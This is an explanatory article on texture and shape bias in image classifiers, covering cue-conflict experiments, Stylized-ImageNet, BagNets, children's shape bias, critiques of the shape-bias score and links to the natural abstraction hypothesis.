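# Data augmentation and the texture or shape bias of image classifiers

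## Texture, shape and the question of shared abstractions

An image classifier is a computer program that takes a picture and gives it a label from a fixed list. A classifier has a texture bias if it relies more on the surface pattern of the thing in the picture (fur, bark, brickwork), and a shape bias if it relies more on the thing's form. Since 2018 researchers have measured these biases in classifiers trained on photographs, compared them with people's, and found that they depend a good deal on data augmentation, the random alteration of the training pictures. The results matter to engineers, who want classifiers that still work on blurred or badly lit pictures. They also bear on the more philosophical question of whether different learners facing the same world come to divide it up in the same way.

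### Classifiers and their photographs

The classifier is a neural network, a long chain of arithmetic whose behaviour depends on millions of adjustable numbers called weights. It takes in pixel values and outputs one score for each class on a list. Nobody writes a rule for "cat". Training consists of feeding the network a labelled photograph, comparing its scores with the right answer, adjusting the weights slightly to raise the right score, and repeating this many millions of times. The network can learn to use any regularity in the pictures that reduces its errors. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018), the study that started most of the argument, gives a typical output in which a standard network shown a photograph of a cat puts 71.1% on "tabby cat", 17.3% on "grey fox" and 3.3% on "Siamese cat".

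The photographs mostly come from ImageNet. *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favourite Dataset* (2024) dates the collection to 2009, when it held over 3 million labelled images in more than 5,000 categories. The collections researchers had used before then had tens of thousands of images. Nearly everyone trains on a subset of ImageNet made for an annual contest, and "ImageNet" on its own usually means this subset. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes the contest's history. The subset has 1,000 classes of animals, plants, foods, tools, and places such as lakesides and valleys. *A degree of image identification at sub-human scales could be possible* (2023) lists 1,281,167 training photographs, or about 1,300 per class, plus 50,000 for validation and 100,000 for testing.

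Each training photograph is labelled only with a class name. The label "tabby cat" doesn't specify whether to classify the image by the cat's ears, its stripes or the sofa. The features the network uses depend on the weights it learns.

Most of the early experiments used convolutional networks (CNNs), which slide small filters across the whole picture. A filter is a grid of weights, often 3 by 3. At each position, the network multiplies the weights by the pixel values underneath and adds up the products, so the sum is large wherever the picture locally matches the filter's pattern, such as an edge running from dark to light. Each layer has many filters, and the next layer slides its own filters over the resulting maps. A single number in that next layer therefore depends on a somewhat larger patch of the original picture, and after a few dozen layers a single number can depend on the whole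 picture. However, the late layers don't have to use how the patches fit together if a tally of small patches is enough to get the label right.

A vision transformer, a design that became common in the early 2020s, cuts the picture into square tiles, typically 16 by 16 pixels. It turns each tile into a list of numbers and adds a code for the tile's position. It then applies an operation called attention, which computes how much weight to give every other tile when updating a given tile and mixes in their numbers accordingly. Opposite corners of the picture can therefore affect one another from the first layer onwards. This design allows the network to use the whole shape of an object, as a deep convolutional network also can, but doesn't show that it does so.

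### A cat's outline and an elephant's skin

A line drawing of a cat shows the animal's shape without its fur. A close-up of an elephant's flank shows only grey wrinkles, with no outline of the elephant, yet the network that recognised the cat above gives "Indian elephant" a probability of 81.4% for this image.

Geirhos and colleagues define shape as the set of contours that describe an object's three-dimensional form. This includes inner contours, such as the line of a foreleg against the chest, as well as the silhouette. They define texture as an image region with spatially stationary statistics. Roughly, this means that two windows of the same size taken from different parts of the region have about the same mix of brightness, colour and line directions. Elephant skin fits this definition, but a cat does not, because a window over the ear looks very different from one over the belly.

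Shape and texture occur together in ordinary photographs. A cat has both a cat's outline and a cat's fur, so high accuracy on these photographs doesn't show which cue a classifier used. Geirhos and colleagues therefore separated the cues artificially, by giving a cat the skin texture of an elephant. Texture can also be a useful cue. Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019) point out in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks* that ImageNet includes many dog breeds with similar shapes, and that a model may need the texture of the coat to tell them apart.

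The definitions do not separate texture from shape cleanly. A single bottle counts as shape because its contours give it a form and its statistics change from neck to base. A photograph of a hundred bottles side by side counts as texture under the statistical definition, because any large window holds about the same mix of necks and bases as any other. Geirhos and colleagues make this point themselves, and some of their "texture" images are rows of repeated objects. Hermann and colleagues define texture more loosely, including natural surfaces such as dog fur, small units repeating across space, and surface noise. One of their test sets uses figures that the psychologist David Navon introduced in the 1970s, in which many small copies of one letter form a different, larger letter. The small letters serve as the "texture", although each is as much a shape as the large one.

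Local shape, the form of a part such as an ear or a wheel, does not fit neatly under either "shape" or "texture". An ear has contours, but it also fits inside a small patch, so a network could detect ears and whiskers and add up the evidence without registering where on the animal they were. Such a network would be using neither texture in the strict sense nor global shape (the arrangement of the whole). An experiment with only the categories "shape" and "texture" has to count local shape as one or the other.

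### Augmentation and invariance

Data augmentation means randomly altering each training picture before the network gets it, while keeping the label. In random-crop augmentation, the network might get the head and shoulder of a photograph labelled "tabby cat" on one pass and mostly the flank and tail on the next, each enlarged to full size. This was standard practice when Geirhos and colleagues ran their tests. Other kinds of augmentation distort the colours, blur the picture or add noise. Augmentation is usually used because a network that gets a slightly different picture on every pass has a harder time memorising the training set and tends to do better on photographs it has not trained on.

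A trained model is invariant to a given change in its input if its output stays the same when the input changes in that way. For example, a classifier that returns "tabby cat" for both a colour photograph and a grey copy is invariant to the loss of colour, at least on that picture.

Augmentation pushes a network towards invariance, because any feature that the random alteration scrambles stops predicting the label. But a network loses information as it becomes invariant. Distorting colours does little harm to recognising cats but more to telling lemons from oranges, both of which are ImageNet classes. A network fully invariant to colour would have to tell them apart by outline and peel. Whoever chooses the augmentations therefore decides in part, perhaps without realising it, what information the network may discard.

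### What children do with a "dax"

The human side of the comparison goes back to 1988, when the psychologists Barbara Landau, Linda Smith and Susan Jones showed a child a small U-shaped wooden toy, blue and about two inches square, and said "This is a dax," a word they had picked because no child would know it. Scientific American's *For Word Learning, Size Matters If You're A Dog* describes the procedure. The researchers then presented seven other toys. Some had the same shape but were larger or smaller, some were made of cloth or sponge, and some had the same size and texture but a different shape. The researchers either asked whether each toy was a dax or held up two and asked which one was.

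*Known and Novel Noun Extensions* (Yoshida and Smith, 2003) reports that the children extended the word to every object of the right shape, even those made of metal mesh instead of wood or a hundred times the size. Smith is an author of both studies. Psychologists call this tendency the shape bias, and machine-learning researchers use the same phrase for networks.

Cimpian and Markman (2005), in *The Absence of a Shape Bias in Children's Word Learning*, argued that the task itself produces children's shape bias. Across six experiments, the bias disappeared when the objects were more complex or appeared in a context, and when the children did not have to pick one of the objects on offer. A later meta-analysis by Abdelrahim and Frank, first presented in 2024, makes it hard to attribute the bias to the task alone. *Examining the robustness and generalizability of the shape bias* pools 71 studies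 and finds a robust effect overall. However, its I², a measure of disagreement between studies, is 0.95, which means that about 95% of the variation in the results reflects real differences between the studies rather than chance in sampling. Most of the children in the pooled studies spoke English. The effect looks real, but its size seems to depend heavily on how the experimenter asks the question.

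Yoshida and Smith argue that children learn the shape bias. Most of the first 300 nouns a child learns refer to things of similar shape, so a child who knows "ball" and "cup" has good reason to expect the next noun to work the same way. Familiar words can also draw attention away from shape. When Yoshida and Smith showed English- and Japanese-speaking three-year-olds an ambiguous object and called it by a name they knew, the children attended to shape if the name belonged to a category organised by shape, such as "egg", but not if it belonged to one organised more by colour or material, such as "pickle".

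*Reproducibility and a Unifying Explanation* (Kucker, Samuelson and colleagues, 2019), a review of thirty years of this work, reports two more findings consistent with this account. The number of words a child can say predicts the shape bias better than the child's age does, and young children taught early to attend to shape later learned nouns faster outside the laboratory. The review also reports that children around their first birthday recognise things largely by distinctive parts, such as a duck's bill, a cat's whiskers or the wheels on a car, and begin to abstract the whole three-dimensional form closer to the age of two.

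On this account, the human preference for shape also depends on what the learner has encountered, so it would be hasty to contrast a built-in human preference with a machine that has to be taught everything. The dax experiment tested people's first guess about what a new word covers, which is a different task from naming a familiar animal in a photograph. The 1988 result gave people a reason to expect that humans would call a cat with elephant skin a cat, but it did not establish that they would.

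### What researchers expected of networks

Before 2018, the common view was that convolutional networks also recognised objects by shape, with successive layers combining edges into parts such as wheels and windows, and then parts into a whole car. Geirhos and colleagues call this the shape hypothesis and quote two well-known statements of it from 2015. Nikolaus Kriegeskorte, a neuroscientist, wrote that a network acquires "complex knowledge about the kinds of shapes associated with each category". Yann LeCun and his co-authors described middle layers that recognise parts of familiar objects and later layers that detect objects as combinations of those parts.

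People had reason to believe that convolutional networks recognise objects by shape. Pictures of what activates the later layers often show recognisable object parts. The networks were also the best available predictors of activity in the brain regions primates use to recognise objects, and shape is the most important cue in human object recognition. A 2017 study by Ritter and colleagues reported that networks had a shape bias "just like children".

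In hindsight, this evidence did not quite establish that networks classify by global shape. A unit that responds to wheels is evidence of local shape, but it doesn't show whether later layers use the wheels' positions. Ritter and colleagues had compared shape with colour, and a network that prefers shape to colour can still prefer texture to shape. Some contrary results had also been published, though nobody had put them together. Networks could still classify images whose overall layout had been scrambled into texture, and they did badly on sketches, which keep the outline but remove the surface. In 2015 Gatys and colleagues found that a simple classifier lost hardly any accuracy when it used only a network's texture statistics, which record which features occur together but not where. This result is awkward for the shape hypothesis because it suggests that classifying ImageNet images never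 required global shape.

### The natural abstraction hypothesis

John Wentworth, a researcher in AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people want), stated the wider question most clearly in *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (2021). An abstraction here is a summary that keeps what matters elsewhere and drops the rest. A litre of air contains an astronomical number of molecules, but a few numbers such as temperature and pressure are enough for nearly anything that happens across the room. The hypothesis is first that, for most of the physical world, the information about a system that is relevant far away is much smaller than the system itself, and that these small summaries are the objects and concepts people ordinarily use. It is also that the summaries are "natural", meaning that a wide variety of learners will come to use approximately the same ones.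 *Natural Abstractions* (Lang, Chan and Jenner, 2023) shortens this to the claim that many cognitive systems learn to use similar abstractions. Wentworth later gave it a formal version, with conditions on what he calls natural latents. He argues that if the hypothesis is true, alignment becomes much simpler, since a machine would tend to arrive at human concepts without anyone having to spell them out.

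Abstraction and invariance are closely related. Having the concept "cat" means treating many different arrangements of fur and light as the same thing and ignoring most of the detail. In Wentworth's view, the world determines which details can be ignored, but in a training run, whoever writes the augmentation code makes part of that decision.

Two networks can have the same design and the same 1.28 million labelled training photographs, but one may be trained on heavily cropped versions and the other on blurred and recoloured versions. Hermann and colleagues found that such choices change how often a network classifies images by shape. If a change to the training code can alter what a network ignores, it is unclear in what sense the world determines the network's abstractions.

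A defender of the hypothesis could reply that both networks learned "cat" and differ only in the evidence they use to detect one, much as two birdwatchers can agree on what a robin is while one identifies it by song and the other by plumage. This reply needs evidence that the two networks' concepts still match when the cues no longer occur together. Another reply is that augmentation changes the learner's world, for example by showing it only fragments of animals, and that the hypothesis does not claim learners in different worlds will agree. But if every change to the training pictures counts as a change of world, it is unclear what disagreement between two learners would count against the hypothesis.

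## The cat with elephant skin: the cue-conflict experiment

Geirhos and colleagues ran their picture of a cat with elephant skin through ResNet-50, a widely used 50-layer convolutional network. The network assigned a probability of 63.9% to "Indian elephant", 26.4% to "indri" (a lemur) and 9.6% to "black swan". All other classes, including cats, shared the remaining 0.1% or so.

One picture could be a fluke, so the team made 1,280 cue-conflict images, each combining the shape of one object with the texture of another. They tested people and four networks on them. The networks, all trained on ImageNet, were AlexNet, GoogLeNet, VGG-16 and ResNet-50.

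### Taking the texture away

To find out whether a network uses shape, the team first tried the obvious method of removing everything else. They collected 160 colour photographs of single objects on white backgrounds, ten for each of 16 categories. The categories were five animals (cat, dog, bear, elephant and bird), five vehicles (car, truck, bicycle, boat and airplane) and six other objects (chair, clock, bottle, knife, oven and keyboard). From each photograph they made a greyscale copy, a solid black silhouette, and a line drawing produced by an edge-detection program.

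People and networks both recognised nearly all the colour and grey versions. The networks' colour result is partly due to selection, because the team replaced any photograph that one of the four networks got wrong. The networks did much worse than people on silhouettes, and the gap was wider on line drawings. *Beyond accuracy* (Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann, 2020), a later analysis of the same human data, reports average accuracy on the silhouettes of 75% for people and 54% for convolutional networks.

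The networks' poor results on drawings could reflect domain shift rather than little use of shape. They had trained on photographs, and networks tend to do badly on any image whose overall statistics differ from those of the training set. A thin black line on white paper does not produce the same filter responses as the boundary between a cat and a sofa, so a network could rely heavily on outlines in photographs and still fail on a drawing. Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge this confound and address it by using pictures that have texture all over, as photographs do, but the wrong texture for the object.

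### How style transfer works

The researchers made pictures such as the cat with elephant skin using style transfer, a method that Gatys, Ecker and Bethge (2015) introduced in *A Neural Algorithm of Artistic Style* to repaint photographs in the style of Van Gogh or Kandinsky. It needs a content image (here the cat), a style image (the elephant skin) and a convolutional network already trained to recognise objects.

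The program first runs the cat photograph through the network and records how strongly each filter responds at each position in one of the later layers. These responses determine which objects are in the picture and how they are arranged, but only loosely constrain the exact pixel values.

It then runs the elephant skin through the same network and records something different. For every pair of filters in a layer, it multiplies their two responses at each position and adds up the products over all positions:

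G_ij = Σ_k F_ik × F_jk

Here F_ik is the response of filter i at position k. The table of all these sums is called a Gram matrix. Suppose one filter responds to creases and another to grey patches, and their responses at three positions are 2, 0, 1 and 1, 0, 3 respectively. The sum is 2×1 + 0×0 + 1×3 = 5. Rearranging the positions while keeping each pair of responses together leaves the sum unchanged. The Gram matrix therefore records that creases and grey occur together but not where, which is why it can represent texture.

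Finally, the program starts from an image of random noise and runs it through the network too. It computes a content loss (half the sum of squared differences between the noise image's filter responses and the cat's) and a style loss (scaled squared differences between the two sets of Gram matrices, added up over several layers). The total is

L = α × content loss + β × style loss

where α and β set how much each part counts. The program works out which small change to each pixel would reduce L, makes the changes, and repeats. The network's weights stay fixed and only the picture changes, until the noise has turned into something with the cat's layout and the elephant's surface.

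Gatys and colleagues warn that content and style cannot be completely separated. Usually no image matches both targets exactly, so the result is a compromise that depends on the weights α and β. With too much weight on style, the photograph's content nearly vanishes. In a cue-conflict experiment, this means that one cue can be fainter than the other. Hermann and colleagues note that the method is also somewhat circular, because style transfer relies on the features of an ImageNet-trained convolutional network, and the experiment then uses the resulting images to test other networks of that kind.

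### Making the 1,280 images

The team picked 48 texture images, three per category, again keeping only those that all four networks classified correctly. If a network couldn't recognise a patch of elephant skin on its own, the team could learn nothing from its failure to recognise the skin on a cat. For animals they used close-ups of fur or hide, and for manufactured things they mostly used images of many copies of the same object.

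The 160 objects and 48 textures allow 7,680 pairs, too many for one sitting. The team therefore made five images for each combination of the 16 shape categories and 16 texture categories, 1,280 in total. In 80 of these, the shape and texture come from the same category (such as a bicycle shape with a bicycle texture). These images have no conflict, so the team left them out of the analysis and used the other 1,200.

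### What the participants did

Ten people classified the cue-conflict images, each sitting in a dark cabin with their chin on a rest. Each trial showed a small square in the centre of the screen for 300 milliseconds, then the picture, then 200 milliseconds of visual noise. The participant then had 1,500 milliseconds to click on one of 16 icons, one per category. The noise was meant to limit feedback processing, in which later stages of the human visual system send signals back to earlier ones. This made the comparison with the networks fairer, because they passed information only forwards.

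The paper says each image was shown for 300 milliseconds in the main text but 200 in the appendix. With either duration, the human results describe what people see at a glance. Only 200 milliseconds fits the stated trial length of 2,200 milliseconds (300 + 200 + 200 + 1,500) and the 47 minutes that the appendix gives for 1,280 trials. The 2020 analysis by Geirhos and colleagues also gives 200 milliseconds.

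Before the experiment, participants practised on 320 ordinary photographs, with a low beep after each mistake. The instructions for the cue-conflict images did not mention shape or texture. Participants were told to click on the category they saw, to guess if unsure, and that "There is no right or wrong answer".

The networks classified the same pictures. Each network assigns a probability to each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes, so the team used WordNet, a database that arranges words by kind, to group the classes into the 16 categories. For instance, "tabby cat" counts as "cat".

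### The shape-bias score

The score uses only the images that a person or network classified correctly by one cue or the other. If n_s is the number of images given the shape's label and n_t the number given the texture's label, then

shape bias = n_s / (n_s + n_t)

When people named either the shape or the texture, they named the shape 95.9% of the time. By the same measure, AlexNet scored 42.9%, GoogLeNet 31.2%, ResNet-50 22.1% and VGG-16 17.2%, so all four networks named the texture more often. The networks also differed a good deal, with AlexNet fairly close to an even split and VGG-16 naming the texture almost five times as often as the shape.

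In an appendix, Geirhos and colleagues report a similar texture bias in a deeper network, a wider one, a very compact one, and one trained on a different photograph collection, Open Images, so the result is unlikely to be specific to the four networks or to ImageNet. Later in the study, they got a ResNet-50 to favour shape by retraining it on stylized images, so the experiment's design does not force a network to go by texture.

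### Telling people to ignore the shape

The participants may have taken "the object you see" to mean the thing with the outline, and could just as well have answered by texture. To check, the team gave the same images to two more groups of ten. The group told to ignore the textures and click on the shape answered almost identically to the neutral group. The group told to ignore the shapes and click on the texture still showed a substantial shape bias.

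Geirhos and colleagues take this to mean that people use shape by default and find it extremely hard to stop. The first claim is well supported, since the neutral group behaved just like people trying to use shape.

The second half is less certain. Hermann and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that the texture group named the right texture on only 14.2% of trials, compared with the 6.25% expected from guessing among 16 icons. Participants may have been unable to ignore the shape, or many of the textures may have been hard for anyone to identify once style transfer had applied them to another object, as later critics of the stimuli also argued. The instructions alone can't distinguish between these explanations.

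### What the ratio leaves out

The formula excludes every image for which the answer matched neither the shape nor the texture. Geirhos and colleagues mention in a footnote that a substantial fraction of the images seemed hard for both people and networks. Hermann and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 whose answers matched the shape on 11.7% of the images and the texture on 48.4%, so about 40% matched neither.

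Out of 1,200 images, that comes to roughly 140 answers by shape, 581 by texture and 479 by neither. The shape bias excludes the 479 images, so it is 140 / (140 + 581), or about 19%. If a change to the training cut the texture answers from 581 to 140 and left the shape answers the same, the shape bias would rise to 50%, even though the network would recognise no more shapes than before.

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) make the same objection in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*. A network that correctly identifies 8% of the shapes and 2% of the textures has the same shape bias, 80%, as one that identifies 80% and 20%. They also show that the results depend heavily on which answers are allowed. Across a range of convolutional networks, the networks identified an average of 20% of shapes and 30% of textures when only the benchmark's own categories counted, but 4% and 21% when they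 could answer with any of the 1,000 ImageNet classes. Putting these averages into the formula gives shape biases of 40% and 16%, respectively.

These results don't suggest that the networks classified the images mainly by shape, since their answers matched texture more often than shape on either list. But a shape-bias score is hard to interpret without the shape match and texture match beside it.

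### Silhouettes filled with the wrong texture

The size of the bias also depends on how the conflict is made. As a check on style transfer, Geirhos and colleagues cut textures into the shapes of objects, such as a cat-shaped piece of elephant skin, and tested 32 people on them. People still favoured shape, but the networks' texture bias was weaker. The team found these results much harder to interpret, because the cut-outs do not separate shape from texture as clearly as the style-transfer images do.

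In *Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape*, Baker, Lu and colleagues (2018) independently used nearly the same kind of picture. They filled 40 silhouettes, half of them animals and half manufactured objects, with the surface of something else. One was a teapot with the dimples of a golf ball, and another was a camel with zebra stripes. They tested VGG-19, a slightly deeper relative of VGG-16, on these pictures, with all 1,000 classes as possible answers.

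VGG-19's top answer matched the shape on 5 of the 40 images, the texture on 4, and neither on the other 31. For an airplane with otter fur, its top three answers were "hatchet", "nail" and "hook". The shape-bias formula counts only the nine images where the top answer matched the shape or the texture, so it gives 56%, which would make VGG-19 a shape-biased network. Comparing the probabilities of the two correct labels uses all 40 images, and texture had the higher probability on 23 of them. Shape had the higher probability for 14 of the 20 manufactured objects but only 3 of the 20 animals.

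The 23 to 17 result is much weaker evidence for a texture bias than the style-transfer result. *Configural relations in humans and deep convolutional neural networks*, a 2023 follow-up, overstates it by summarising the experiment as showing that networks classified by texture when the cues conflicted.

### Scrambled parts and jagged edges

The other experiments by Baker and colleagues are more informative because they distinguish local from global shape. Three of them removed or replaced the usual surface. Neither VGG-19 nor AlexNet gave the right top answer for any of 40 outline drawings or 20 photographs of glass figurines. VGG-19 labelled a glass goose "web site". VGG-19 did better on black silhouettes, placing the right label among its top five for 20 out of 40, but that fell to 9 when the researchers coloured the same silhouettes red. Domain shift could explain much of the poor performance,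 as it could in the tests by Geirhos's team, though the silhouettes show that the networks could use contours to some extent.

The researchers took six silhouettes that VGG-19 had classified correctly and altered them in two ways. First, they rearranged the parts, so that a camel still had its legs, head and hump, but in the wrong places. VGG-19 still ranked the right label in its top five for five of the six, while ten people who saw each picture for one second identified only 23% of them. Second, they kept the overall form but gave the contour a sawtooth edge. Another ten people identified 92% of these pictures, while VGG-19 did not rank the right label in its top five for any of them.

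The reversal suggests that the network relied on pieces of contour and made little use of how they fitted together. However, six pictures and one network are limited evidence, and the sawtooth edge may do more than remove local shape. VGG-19 often labelled the jagged figures as poodles and other curly-coated dogs, so the teeth may have acted as a misleading texture.

Baker and colleagues conclude that such networks do not appear to represent global shape at all. Their tests don't establish this, since a network could represent global shape without using it in its final answer. They acknowledge this and call it the latency problem. They also leave open whether different training pictures could teach a network to classify by global shape, though they suspect that even pictures chosen for that purpose would fail.

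## Stylized-ImageNet: the same network retrained without useful texture

Geirhos and colleagues suspected that ResNet-50 relied on texture because texture was enough to classify ImageNet photographs. To test this, they built a second training set, Stylized-ImageNet, in which texture does not help predict the label. They repainted every ImageNet photograph in the style of a randomly chosen painting and kept its original label. One lemur might have the brushwork of a seascape and another that of a portrait, so a network could not learn to recognize lemurs by their fur.

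### Repainting ImageNet

The styles came from 79,434 paintings in Painter by Numbers, a collection on the data-science site Kaggle. The program stylized each photograph once, using a painting drawn at random. A photograph of a lemur therefore keeps the same style throughout training, and style varies only from one photograph to another.

The team used a fast method called AdaIN (adaptive instance normalization), which Huang and Belongie introduced in 2017. It runs the photograph and the painting through a trained network and, for each filter, takes the mean and the standard deviation of its responses across the picture. It then gives the photograph's responses the painting's mean and standard deviation:

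new response = σ_p × (x − μ_c) / σ_c + μ_p

Here x is the filter's response at one position in the photograph, μ_c and σ_c are the mean and standard deviation of its responses across the photograph, and μ_p and σ_p are those for the painting. For example, if a filter's responses at four positions in the photograph are 1, 1, 5 and 5, their mean is 3 and their standard deviation is 2. If the painting's mean is 10 and its standard deviation is 1, the new responses are 9, 9, 11 and 11. The high responses stay in the same places, which preserves the layout, but the mean and standard deviation now match the painting's. Another network turns the altered responses back into a picture.

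The cue-conflict images came from the method of Gatys and colleagues, which was too slow for all of ImageNet. Using a different method for training also meant that the retrained network couldn't do well on the cue-conflict test just by adapting to the quirks of one stylization program. This precaution only partly works, because both methods define style by the statistics of a trained network's filter responses. The test with cut-out silhouettes is a better safeguard because it involves no style transfer, and the retrained network identified the shape more often than the ordinary one there too.

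### From 22% to 81%

Training on Stylized-ImageNet raised ResNet-50's shape bias on the cue-conflict images from 22% to 81%. In many of the 16 categories, the retrained network came close to people's scores. AlexNet and VGG-16 also shifted towards shape. The architectures were unchanged, so they do not force these networks to rely on texture.

The team also tested each network on the kind of picture the other was trained on. They measured top-5 accuracy, which counts an answer as correct if the right label is among the network's five highest-scoring classes. The ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 scored 92.9% on ordinary photographs but only 16.4% on stylized ones. The network trained on stylized pictures scored 79.0% on those and 82.6% on ordinary photographs. A likely explanation is that the second network learned to use features present in both kinds of picture, while much of what the first network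 used disappears with the texture.

According to the appendix, the team started every stylized training run from weights already trained on ImageNet, because this gave better results. The 82.6% figure may therefore partly reflect what the network had learned from ordinary photographs. However, results from other networks trained the same way suggest that stylized training overwrites a good deal of this earlier learning.

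### What a nine-pixel patch is enough for

Those other networks were BagNets, which Wieland Brendel and Matthias Bethge, also on Geirhos's team, designed to classify a picture without using its overall layout. A BagNet is a modified ResNet-50 in which each filter response depends on only a small square patch of the picture. It scores the evidence for each class in each patch and averages the scores over all the patches. It can detect that a picture contains a patch of stripes and a patch of whisker, but not how far apart they are.

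The smallest patches were 9 by 9 pixels, less than 0.2% of the 224 by 224 image. The BagNet with these patches still reached 70.0% top-5 accuracy on ImageNet, where guessing would give 0.5%. Accuracy rose to 80.3% with 17-pixel patches and 86.4% with 33-pixel patches.

Small image patches are therefore enough to put the right label in the top five for most ImageNet photographs. The BagNet result shows that ResNet-50 could reach most of its accuracy without using global shape, though it doesn't show that ResNet-50 classifies this way.

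After training on Stylized-ImageNet, the 9-pixel BagNet reached only 10.0% accuracy on the stylized pictures, so stylization removes most of the class information in such tiny patches. Its accuracy on ordinary photographs fell from 70.0% to 10.9%, but should have stayed much higher if the network had retained its earlier learning. This makes it more likely that the full ResNet-50's 82.6% mostly reflects features that it learned, or at least kept in use, on the stylized pictures.

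A BagNet with 33-pixel patches reached 48.9% on the stylized pictures. Patches that size can hold an eye or a beak, so the network may have used local shape. ResNet-50 scored 30 points higher, so larger regions clearly help, but this may be because they hold bigger parts. Geirhos and colleagues say that Stylized-ImageNet forces a network to integrate information over long distances, which is a weaker claim than that the network learns the arrangement of the whole object. In a later experiment with object anagrams, stylized training did not change the use of configural shape (shape carried only by how the parts are arranged).

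### Accuracy, detection and corruption

Training ResNet-50 only on stylized pictures lowered its top-1 accuracy on ordinary photographs, which counts only the highest-scoring label, from 76.13% to 60.18%. The team therefore tried two other schedules. They trained one network on ordinary and stylized pictures together, then trained a copy of that network further on ordinary photographs alone.

| Training pictures | Top-1 accuracy on ImageNet (%) | Object detection score | Corruption error (lower is better) |
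|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 76.13 | 70.7 | 76.7 |
| Stylized-ImageNet only | 60.18 | 70.6 | 77.3 |
| Both together | 74.59 | 74.0 | 69.3 |
| Both together, then ImageNet | 76.72 | 75.1 | 73.8 |

The detection score measures how well a system that uses the network as its first stage draws a box around each object and names it. Corruption error is measured on ImageNet-C, a set of ImageNet photographs with 15 kinds of artificial damage, including noise, blur, fog and heavy JPEG compression. It is scaled relative to AlexNet's errors, so AlexNet scores 100.

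No single network is best on every measure. The one with the lowest corruption error is 1.5 points less accurate than the ordinary ResNet-50 on undamaged photographs. Further training on ImageNet raises its accuracy to 0.6 points above the ordinary network's, but loses more than half of the improvement in corruption error. The resulting network also trained for much longer than the ordinary one, with 45 passes through a training set of double size and then 60 more through ImageNet, on top of its original training. The comparison includes no network with the same extra training on ordinary photographs, so some of the 0.6-point gain may come from training longer.

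Geirhos and colleagues attribute the benefits to the network's reliance on shape. They argue that noise, rain and snow easily distort local texture but leave an object's shape fairly stable, so a network that relies on shape should cope better. They suggest that people are robust to distortion for the same reason. They also think shape helps with object detection because bounding boxes line up with an object's overall shape.

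The row for the network trained only on stylized pictures doesn't fit this account well. That network had the 81% shape bias, yet its detection score was no better than the ordinary network's and its corruption error was slightly worse. This may be partly because it was a poorer classifier to begin with, which also adds errors on damaged pictures. It did beat the ordinary network on all of the team's own distortion tests except blur. Still, the large gains appeared only with training on both kinds of picture, which suggests that variety in the training set matters at least as much as a preference for shape.

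### Training on edges instead

Stylization makes texture useless as a cue, but it also makes the training images far more varied in appearance, and either change could make a network more robust. Mummadi, Subramaniam and colleagues (2021), in *Does enhanced shape bias improve neural network robustness to common corruptions?*, separated the two effects by training on edge maps, which are black-and-white line drawings that a program extracts from photographs. Edge maps keep contours and remove almost all texture, without adding variety of style. If a preference for shape makes a network robust, edge maps should work at least as well as stylized images.

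The study used 20 ImageNet classes, with 25,784 training photographs, and an 18-layer relative of ResNet-50. Every network except the ordinary baseline trained first on one kind of altered picture, then on a mixture of altered pictures and ordinary photographs. All of them reached about 87% accuracy on undamaged photographs, so differences in basic accuracy do not confound the comparison as they did in the experiment by Geirhos's team.

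The table gives the results on 100 cue-conflict images and the average accuracy on photographs with the 15 kinds of damage. The shape-bias column is calculated from the two columns before it, using the formula of Geirhos and colleagues.

| First-stage training pictures | Shape match (%) | Texture match (%) | Shape bias (%) | Accuracy on damaged photographs (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs | 11 | 39 | 22 | 64.69 |
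| Stylized photographs | 34 | 2 | 94 | 77.64 |
| Edge maps | 46 | 15 | 75 | 62.01 |
| Stylized edge maps | 55 | 6 | 90 | 71.81 |
| Edge maps, with stylized photographs added later | 62 | 5 | 93 | 71.55 |
| Stylized edge maps blended with photographs | 22 | 13 | 63 | 78.96 |

The edge-trained network identified more shapes than the one trained on stylized photographs, but on damaged pictures it was about 16 points worse than that network and slightly worse than the ordinary one. The network that did best on damaged pictures was trained on pictures that were half stylized edge map and half photograph, and it identified only 22% of the shapes.

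Mummadi and colleagues say that training on edge maps produces a stronger shape bias than training on stylized photographs, but this depends on the measure. They count shape answers, called shape match here. By the usual ratio, shape bias, the stylized network scores higher, 94% to 75%, because it gave almost no texture answers. When they cut photographs into 64 squares and shuffled them, the edge-trained network got 11.2% right and the stylized one 18.5%, which suggests that the edge-trained network did depend more on layout. Their main conclusion holds with either measure, since neither ranks the six networks in anything close to the order of their accuracy on damaged photographs.

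The pattern from the small experiment also held with 200 classes. Adding edge maps to stylized training raised the number of shape answers from 273 to 337 out of 880 but lowered accuracy on damaged photographs from 52.4% to 47.7%. The same trade-off appeared in ResNet-50 and in two networks with different architectures, DenseNet-121 and MobileNetV2.

Mummadi and colleagues conclude that stylization works as strong augmentation and that the shift towards shape is a by-product. In their view, stylization varies the pictures' appearance while keeping them close enough to photographs. As evidence, they report that styles from other ImageNet photographs worked nearly as well as styles from paintings.

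The first half of this conclusion is easier to accept than the second. The experiment shows that a network can identify more shapes without becoming more robust, and can become robust while identifying few. It doesn't rule out that shape contributes something when a network trains on stylized photographs. The edge-map condition was also somewhat weak, because edge maps counted for only a hundredth as much as photographs in the second stage of training. The team chose this weight because a larger one reduced accuracy on ordinary photographs.

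### Which kind of damage, and to which objects

An average over 15 kinds of damage can hide large differences between them. Blur, for instance, smears contours, so one might expect it to hurt a network that relies on shape. Qiu, Kan and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Shape-biased CNNs are Not Always Superior in Out-of-Distribution Robustness*, using two ResNet-50s and 64 animal and 64 artefact classes from ImageNet. They pushed one network towards shape by replacing about half of its training pictures with edge maps or similar images that keep contours and suppress repeating surfaces. They pushed the other towards texture by replacing about half with pictures cut into squares that were then shuffled.

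The shape-trained network averaged 45.6% correct, against 41.3% for the texture-trained network. Its lead was large for some kinds of damage, such as Gaussian noise (32.1% against 23.4%) and fog (54.6% against 43.6%). But the texture-trained network did better on all four kinds of blur and on elastic distortion, which stretches and bends the picture. Its lead was 6.6 points for zoom blur but only 0.3 for defocus blur.

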